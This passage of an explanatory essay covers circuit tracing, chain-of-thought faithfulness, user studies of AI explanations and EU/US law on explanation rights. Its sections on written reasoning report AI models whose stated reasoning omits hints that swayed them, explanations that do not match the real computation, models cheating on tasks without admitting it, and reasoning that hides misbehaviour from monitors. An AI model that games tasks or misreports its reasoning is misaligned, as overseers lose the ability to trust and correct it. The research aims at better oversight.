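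For example, a layer with only two numbers could represent three concepts. Sport has the pattern (1, 0), law has (0, 1) and cooking has (−1, −1). The first number is hard to interpret by itself because both sport and cooking change it. An article about a footballer's trial produces (1, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild this exactly from one unit each of sport and law, or from two units of sport, two of law and one of cooking. The strengths add up to 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the description without cooking.

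In a real network, nobody knows the patterns beforehand, so training has to find them in the network's activations on a large body of text. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and label it. The labels are human judgements, and Lindsey and colleagues call some of their own "very rough".

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. To find these connections, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) builds a "replacement model", which replaces parts of the network with more readable components. Like autoencoders, these components use sparse features, but they learn to reproduce what the replaced parts compute, whereas an autoencoder only rebuilds the activations it receives.

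Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million such features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their company, Anthropic. Circuit tracing handles one prompt at a time:

1. The researchers run the prompt and record which features are active.
2. They add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement model and the original. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much the features miss.
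3. They calculate how strongly each feature affects later features and the answer.
4. They remove the features that contribute little and group the rest by meaning.

The result is a diagram called an attribution graph. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One estimated the total as near 92 by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60". The other added only the last digits, 6 and 9, which gives an answer ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

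When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. They had checked that the same features were active when Claude answered the question in that conversation, so the description did not match the calculation. They explain that Claude learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. Its training text contains many accounts of carrying the 1, and a model can learn to imitate them without calculating that way.

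### Changing a feature to see what happens

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original network. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original network and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that Claude identified Texas and then found its capital, although a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used a representation of the state rather than simply recalling a memorised answer.

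Claude also used the last-digit features from the addition problem in unexpected contexts, such as predicting the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The year of publication is the volume number plus the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

In an example closer to the decisions that worry critics of opacity, the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked Claude which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt never mentioned it, and the woman's pregnancy and blood pressure had contributed most to them. When the researchers suppressed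 these features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease, another possible diagnosis it had represented.

Some apparent confirmations are weak evidence, because the technique holds some activations fixed during an intervention and so guarantees that certain effects inside the network will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

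### How much researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so they could explain much less than a quarter of Claude's behaviour. The examples they published are successful cases. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

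Another approach is to train a network that is easier to analyze. In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced most of these connections to zero. They looked for the smallest part of each network that could still do a given simple task. In the sparse networks, this part was about 16 times smaller than in dense ones that predicted text about equally well. When they disabled only this part, performance on the task fell severely.

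*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to individual weights. It reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in dense networks. The sparse models in these tests wrote computer code or simple stories, and one of the dense models had only 70 million parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that institutions would use. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. If this works at scale, researchers could use the sparse network to study the dense one, though they would have to show that the translation was faithful.

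### Whether written reasoning mentions what mattered

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Claude's account of its addition, by contrast, came after the answer. A model that writes first can use its text as working memory, so the text may be part of how it reaches the answer. The text may still leave out something that influenced the answer.

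In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether the explanations GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 gave for their answers revealed what had influenced them. They gave the models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and in one version they reordered the options so that the correct answer in every example was (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question even when it was wrong. Across 13 kinds of task, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported the biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

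In another of their tests, which resembles a decision about a person, they described two people in an ambiguous situation, added weak evidence against one of them, and then changed it to point to the other. A model relying on the evidence should have changed its answer, but the models sometimes chose the person who fitted a social stereotype both times and explained the choice with whichever details supported it.

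Later models learned to reason at length before answering, but their reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked such models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably swayed it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

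Reasoning that omitted a hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not necessarily more honest. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning usually reveals more about a model's behaviour. The two findings are compatible, because a model may reveal more when it has more room to reason, but at any one setting it may write more when it is justifying an answer it reached another way. The OpenAI study concluded that the leading models' reasoning was generally, though not perfectly, informative.

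Newer tests examine more consequential behaviour than multiple-choice answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checks whether models cheat, meaning they pursue a task by means its designers did not intend. AISI reports that every model it tested for this tried to cheat. The models often did not mention cheating in their reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked. OpenAI's own tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, found that when GPT-6 Astra misbehaved, its reasoning contained less evidence of the misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

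Training can also make a model's reasoning more revealing. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and it helped in every case. But reasoning can predict an output without giving its real cause. If a lender's model refused people because they lived in one district, but always wrote "high debt" before refusing them, the phrase would predict the refusals but give a false reason for them.

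### Hard problems with no written steps

If a model can solve a problem only by writing down its steps, at least some of those steps must appear in what it writes. This gave people some reason to trust written reasoning on hard problems, but that reason applies to fewer problems as models get better at solving them without writing down steps.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (AISI, December 2026) that many properties that help people oversee AI are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of their tests measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past problems that would take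 about 6 minutes.

Other researchers got a similar result with a wider range of tasks. In such tests, researchers typically instruct the model to answer immediately, with no explanation or scratch work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need, for Astra to succeed half the time without writing out its reasoning. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

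Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and lower perplexity means better predictions. A perplexity of 8, for example, means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the same relationship. Developers want lower perplexity because it generally makes models more capable, so they are unlikely to accept higher perplexity to keep reasoning visible.

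The network's design also matters. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* suggests that this helps because each pass can carry forward far more information than one written token.

These results show what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and a model that can solve a problem this way may still write an accurate account of how it solved it. But an official probably takes less than 40 minutes to read a routine benefit claim. Although time spent on competition mathematics is not directly comparable to time spent on casework, such a model might well decide many claims before writing anything. Its written reasoning would then be closer to a post hoc explanation.

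### What a refused claimant could use

Evidence that helps an engineer may do little for the person refused. Suppose the benefits office's model refuses 1,000 claims, that poor spelling swayed 100 of these decisions, and that the model's reasoning mentions spelling in 25 of those 100, in line with the rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude, and in none of the other 900. An engineer who reads the 25 has discovered the fault and can start to correct it. A claimant who finds no mention of spelling in the reasoning for her refusal learns very little, because the chance that spelling swayed it falls only from 10 per cent to 75 in 975, or nearly 8 per cent.

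Circuit tracing is also more useful to the engineer than to the claimant. The engineer can trace many refusals and learn something even if only a few of the traces succeed. The claimant needs a trace of her own letter, and she has neither the network's weights nor the training to read a graph. Even if the office gave her a graph that showed nothing improper, the cause might lie in a part of the network that the graph did not capture.

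A successful trace could still help her prove discrimination. Suppose her letter says that she volunteers at a mosque, and the model approves the claim when she deletes that sentence. The office might reply that the model had only used volunteering as evidence that she was not free to work. A trace would count against that reply if it showed that the sentence activated features for Islam and that those features led to the refusal, especially if suppressing them reversed the decision. But she could get much of the same evidence by changing "mosque" to "library" and running the letter again, which requires only the limited what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend.

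Written reasoning is easier for the applicant to use, and for some decisions it hardly matters whether it reflects how the model reached its output. If the office refuses anyone with savings above £16,000, and the model writes that she has £17,000, she can check both the figure and the rule. If she has only £12,000, the stated ground for the refusal is wrong whatever happened inside the network. A loan is different because the lender has more discretion. "Your debts are high for your income" may be true and sound like a good reason even if the refusal had a different cause, and she cannot see whether other people with the same debts were approved.

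A reason given in one case is also not a rule for the next. Peters argued that people tend to hold themselves to the reasons they give. A language model that starts each case afresh cannot follow its earlier reasons unless the office supplies them. Vredenburgh wants institutions to state their rules and justify them, and an office that relied on the model to write a new rationale for each letter would do neither.

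Researchers who think partial understanding is already useful mostly mean that it is useful to developers and supervisors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, accepts that reading a model's reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, as all other known oversight methods do, and recommends using it alongside them. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), based on 25 expert interviews, finds that reading models' reasoning and examining their internals largely work today but may not keep working. Lindsey and colleagues hope that tracing could one day supplement a clinician's expertise, but warn that it is not advanced enough to justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

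That is a good reason to use these methods to find faults, because catching a quarter of them is better than catching none. But using them this way does not fulfil the duties of consideration that Grant and colleagues describe, because an institution owes those duties to each person separately. The claimant can fairly object that the office does not know what her refusal was based on, even if its engineers have learned a good deal from other people's refusals. The office could answer her by having an official decide the claim from the letter and the published rules, and treat the model's reasoning as a draft to check.

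## What explanations do to the people who receive them

An official who treats a model's written reasoning as a draft has to notice when it is wrong. Most experiments on explanations test a similar skill. Researchers give people a task and a model's advice, show only some of them an explanation, and compare how well the groups do. Fewer experiments put people in the position of the person the decision is about.

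### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In the first experiment of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), 1,250 people estimated the selling prices of New York flats. About a fifth worked without a model. The others saw a model's predictions, and the researchers varied only how they presented the model. They described it as using either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and either showed the weight on each feature or left the model as a black box.

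Participants guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. Those who saw the two weights were wrong by $132,000 on average, while the other groups' average errors ranged from $206,000 to $261,000. People who saw all eight weights did worst, so showing more of the model did not make it easier to predict.

Being able to predict the two-feature model's output did not help people use it. They followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box followed theirs, although everyone would have priced ordinary flats more accurately by copying the model. Participants with a model missed the real prices by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, compared with $331,000 for those without one.

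The researchers also included a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this flat far too high. Participants who could see that weight stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw a black box, although the researchers had expected them to notice the problem. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median.

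Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual flat. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, where people made their own estimate before seeing the model's, and in a fourth when people saw a message that the flat was unusual. A bank could copy both measures at little expense by asking loan officers to form a view before they see the score, and by flagging applicants who differ from most past borrowers.

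Post hoc explanations have not done much better with doctors. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. Half saw only a model's advice. The other half also saw heatmaps of the X-rays, a form of saliency map. Without advice, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore recovered about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could be due to chance.

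The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent to 87.7 per cent when they saw a model's prediction. Adding a saliency map brought it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

Some studies are more encouraging. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a gain from explanations, but the researchers showed participants only correct advice, so anything that made people more willing to agree with the model would have looked like an improvement. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) included wrong predictions in a task where people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When people working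 alone and the AI were both wrong, they tended to move to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation, possibly because a bad argument for a wrong answer prompted them to think again.

### Relying on a model at the right times

People over-rely on a model when they follow wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject right advice. In Max Schemmer and colleagues' 2023 experiment with deceptive hotel reviews, people under-relied on advice that was right 86 per cent of the time. Buijsman reports that the control group was right 55.5 per cent of the time without the advice and 53.9 per cent with it. When participants disagreed with the advice, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time, even though the researchers paid them extra for each correct answer.

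Telling people how accurate a model is does little to change how often they agree with it. In another study that Buijsman describes, people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate.

People may rely too much on a model because the better it is, the less they gain from their own effort, as Dell'Acqua sets out in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Suppose a recruiter can always judge a candidate correctly by reading the application carefully, but dislikes doing so as much as she would dislike a 20-point drop in her chance of being right. With a model that is 75 per cent accurate, careful reading improves her chance by 25 points, so she reads and is always right. With one that is 85 per cent accurate, reading adds only 15 points, so she copies the model and is right 85 per cent of the time,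 which is worse than she did with the less accurate model.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, purely on the candidates' mathematical ability, which he knew from test scores. Some had no AI, and others had a model that was 75, 85 or 100 per cent accurate. Recruiters with the 75 per cent model spent more time on each application and followed the model's advice less often than those with the 85 per cent model.

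The effect on recruiters' decisions was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates from the published tables that recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the worse model and 74.4 per cent with the better one. The difference between the two models was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence. Recruiters with the better model did slightly better than those without AI, although Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that they did worse.

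Collins doubts that the result would replicate, partly because the instructions also contained warmer praise for the better model. He concludes instead that the 85 per cent model would have beaten the recruiters it advised by more than ten points if they had let it decide. Letting the model decide works for a task with a known right answer, such as predicting a test score, but it is less helpful if an institution employs the human partly to give reasons or hear objections.

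None of these recruiters received explanations, but the same reasoning suggests when explanations could help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they might gain. They tested this by having people find the exits of mazes with the help of a simulated AI. If the AI only names an exit, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if it also draws its route, she can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. Explanations that made checking easier in this way reduced over-reliance. Similarly, if an explanation halved the effort of reading an application, the recruiter in the example would find it worth checking the 85 per cent model too.

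Many explanations make people more willing to follow advice without helping them check it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) added written explanations to an AI's advice and measured how often people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. The explanations improved this combined score by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single verdict, and by 3.8 when it gave separate advice for each type of input. But people did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. In one comparison, they rejected it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, with no clear difference between the two.

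People's scores can rise like this even if explanations only make them more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and people follow 75 per cent of its right advice and 60 per cent of its wrong advice. If they are right whenever they reject wrong advice, they get 60 cases right by following the AI and 8 by rejecting its advice, for a total of 68. Now suppose an explanation makes them five percentage points more likely to follow either kind of advice. They get 64 + 7 = 71 cases right, although they have become worse at catching mistakes. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same explanation would not have changed their score.

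Language models produce fluent explanations for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a large experiment in which explanations increased people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Over-reliance fell when answers cited sources or when the explanations of wrong answers were visibly inconsistent. A further experiment with 400 people tested a warning not to rely on the model, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but they generally did not help people tell when to rely on the model.

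Explanations may also have opposing effects on whether people follow wrong advice. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), gave 200 people a price-classification task with AI advice, showed some of them how each feature had affected the advice, and counted how often people abandoned a right answer for a wrong one the AI suggested. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent made this mistake less often, other things being equal. But they also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with making the mistake more often. The researchers controlled who saw explanations but only measured these attitudes, so the attitudes may not have caused the mistakes.

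In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to look at the evidence behind its verdict. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These are correlations, and the one between trust and using explanations was fairly weak. Even so, a sceptical loan officer may get more use from a link to the applicant's bank records than from a paragraph of reasoning.

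Explanations can also reduce overreliance. In a 2024 study that Buijsman cites, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after it became less accurate. Perhaps people could check the explanations because each step of a puzzle's solution either follows logically or doesn't. A prediction that a loan applicant will default can't be checked this way, because it doesn't follow logically from her debts.

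### Accepting an unfavourable decision

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

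The researchers present this as good news for courts. Explanations increased trust mainly because people felt that the court respected them, and a losing party who feels respected may reasonably decide not to spend money on a hopeless appeal. But the same results could mean that explanations pacify people who ought to appeal. A general description of how the AI works is little evidence of whether it was right in a particular case, yet it lowered people's intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of their own case did.

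The right reading depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a court makes 100 unfavourable rulings, 20 of them mistaken, and 60 per cent of the losing parties appeal whether or not the ruling was right. Twelve of the mistakes then reach a higher court. If a soothing explanation lowers the appeal rate to 45 per cent for everyone, only nine do. A more informative explanation might lead 16 of the 20 wronged people to appeal and only 24 of the other 80. The higher court would then hear 40 appeals instead of 60, but would correct more mistakes. To tell these effects apart, an experiment has to include both right and wrong rulings and compare how often people appeal each kind.

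Metikoš and van Domselaar also connect contesting a decision with dignity. An explanation that makes people feel respected but leads to fewer corrections does not necessarily serve their dignity, because a court that gives a person a soothing but false account has not respected her, even if she feels that it has.

Explanations could also change whom people blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that a system that gives reasons can look like an agent that deserves blame, which draws attention away from its developers. They also worry that explanations make the people subject to a decision seem responsible for it. If a bank tells a refused applicant that lower debt would have got her the loan, people may conclude that the refusal was her fault, even if she could not realistically have reduced the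 debt or the model was wrong about her.

In one experiment in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 209 people read about a company whose AI had rejected a job applicant called Taylor. In different versions of the story, the AI gave no reason, said that Taylor lacked experience, or said that it had rejected her because she was a woman. Saying that she lacked experience did not change how much people blamed the AI, its developer or the company. The sexist explanation made them blame the developer and the company more, but not the AI.

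The researchers found similar results among 406 people who read about a hospital's AI, except that these participants also blamed the AI slightly more after a sexist explanation than after an ordinary one. These results count against the prediction that explanations shift blame from people to machines. The participants did not say how much they blamed Taylor, so the worry about decision subjects remains unresolved. The results also suggest that companies have a reason to be selective about what they explain, because revealing discrimination attracts blame, while giving a harmless-sounding reason attracts no more blame than staying silent.

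### Avoiding explanations

People who use a model may prefer not to know how it works. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which participants, acting as loan officers, allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation when given the option.

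Some participants earned a bonus if the loan was repaid, so they could gain from following the AI even if it discriminated. They were keener than others to see its predictions but more likely to avoid explanations, especially when they knew the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay did not depend on repayment. The gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details. They apparently avoided explanations because they did not want to learn that they were profiting from discrimination, rather than because they disliked explanations in general.

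A second experiment removed fairness as a factor and found that people still undervalued explanations. An AI had rated a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether that was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years on a full-time professional course. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they could now discount the rating if the gap had caused it. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose only when the researchers guided them through this reasoning, and then by 23.7 per cent.

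Explanations that staff can choose not to read are a weak safeguard against discrimination, because the loan officers who gain most from a biased model are the least likely to read them. A bank could show officers the explanation automatically or stop tying their pay to results, but it would be safer to also give the explanation to the applicant, who has a strong reason to read it.

### Why explanations so often make little difference

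*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies, which often gave inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance. In one experiment it describes, explaining single predictions improved people's performance no more than showing them how confident the model was. This could mean that explanations do not help people make better decisions.

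Buijsman blames the explanation methods instead, citing several studies in which people who saw feature attributions or counterfactuals were no better at predicting what the model would do next than people who didn't.

This point is fair for those studies, but it does not fit the experiments with flats. People who saw the two weights could predict the model better, so by Buijsman's own test they understood it better, but they still missed its mistake. To catch it, they would also have had to ask whether a third bathroom in a tiny flat was worth $350,000.

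*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. It calculates how well an ideal decision-maker could do using only participants' unaided decisions, and how much better it could do with the explanations as well. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained almost nothing that could have improved their judgement, so it is unsurprising that they hardly benefited. When people had to spot deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably helped.

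A loan officer who can already see that an applicant has high debt gains little from learning that the model used that fact. She may gain a lot from learning that the model used a recent house move, if she knows that the applicant moved to start a better job. The paper suggests first finding out what people decide without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lacked.

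So both readings are partly right. Current methods often fail to explain the model, and even a good explanation of the model may not help someone who needs to know whether its answer is true. Explanations probably helped in the mazes because they made the answer easier to check, but a lender can rarely check a model's answer. An explanation may still help a loan officer find a wrong figure or an irrelevant reason, if she takes the time to look.

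For the refused applicant, however, being able to predict the model's decisions may be enough. She can plan if she knows how the bank would treat her with less debt or a steady job, even if she can never tell whether its forecast about her was right. The experiments with flats suggest that a simple model with two visible weights would help her predict this, but that one with eight might not. The participants were estimating prices, though, and it is still unknown whether refused applicants would plan better if they could see such a model.

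## What the law requires to be explained

Three EU laws entitle people to an explanation in certain circumstances, and a US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who owes it | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 13–15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation in charge of processing the data | The logic involved, and what the processing means for the person |
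| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects, based on a listed high-risk system, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The organisation using the system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
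| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit, or a similar unfavourable decision | The lender | The specific main reasons |

### The dispute over the GDPR

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that makes solely automated decisions must tell people so when it obtains their data. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later. All three articles require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

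None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision. That right appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. Goodman and Flaxman put a "right to explanation" in the title of their 2016 paper. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such right, only a right to general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

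On the narrow reading, the bank could tell every applicant that it considers jobs, debts and credit history, without explaining why it refused a particular applicant. Some courts accepted roughly that. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required disclosure only of the factors' weights across all cases. But a factor with a large overall weight may have made no difference in a particular person's case.

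### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency disclosed her score to her and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

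In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the credit agency SCHUFA argued that it had not made a decision about a loan applicant because it only gave the lender her score. The CJEU pointed out that, on this argument, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation and the lender could not give her one, because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

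A credit agency therefore cannot escape Article 22 just because someone at the bank signs the refusal. The judgment does not specify how often the bank must depart from the score before the score no longer counts as the decision. The score would surely still be decisive if loan officers approved 2 in every 100 applicants with low scores, but probably not if they approved 40.

### What an explanation has to contain

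In February 2025, the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

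An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive the data about her, the formula, and her value for each factor. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency's account was true.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", but it did not adopt the expert's list. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The organisation must still explain the decision when its model is complicated. The court suggested that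 it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

Under this ruling, a bank could not satisfy the GDPR by publishing a formula with a million terms. With the five-term formula, it could tell the applicant who scored 0.50 that it used her job, her debts and her credit history, and that she needed 0.65. It could add that a steady job alone would have given her 0.60, low debt alone 0.70, and a short credit history 0.40. These statements cover all the data the bank used. If the bank gave her only the counterfactual about debt, she might never learn that her job mattered too. With twenty features, the bank would need twenty such statements, and they would still omit any interactions within the 190 pairs of features.

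The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to refuse an explanation. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the court found it incompatible with the GDPR.

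Metikoš (*A Procedural Sedative*, 2025) doubts that the ruling will help people much. He argues that it gives them a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. Organisations write the explanations themselves, and they have an interest in reassuring people instead of exposing their mistakes. He also expects them to use the trade-secret procedure to cause delays, since the authorities already have too much work.

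The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true. A bank that blamed a refusal on late rent when its formula counted debt would break the law, even if its explanation sounded plausible. Metikoš's criticism is stronger as a point about how hard it is to prove an explanation false. The explanation CK received looked false because it contradicted the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she would have had little reason to question it.

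### The fine against Uber

Breaking these rules can lead to large fines. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026 by the European Data Protection Board, the Dutch authority found that Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers gave the drivers low ratings, and closed the accounts permanently if the low ratings continued. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out.

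The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Uber has stopped both practices but appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

The first question under Article 22 of the GDPR is whether an organisation may automate the decision at all. Uber therefore could not have made an unlawful suspension lawful just by explaining it more clearly to the driver.

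### Credit and high-risk AI

The Consumer Credit Directive's rules, which have applied since 20 November 2026, cover more lending decisions than the GDPR's. The duty to explain arises whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the decision. A bank might let a model approve loans but send everyone else to loan officers who do not see the scores. If the officers lend to 140 of the 560 people they see, the refusals are probably not solely automated, and the GDPR's duty may not apply. The directive's duty still would, because a model helped to assess each applicant. A refused applicant could therefore ask about the model as well as the officer's reasons.

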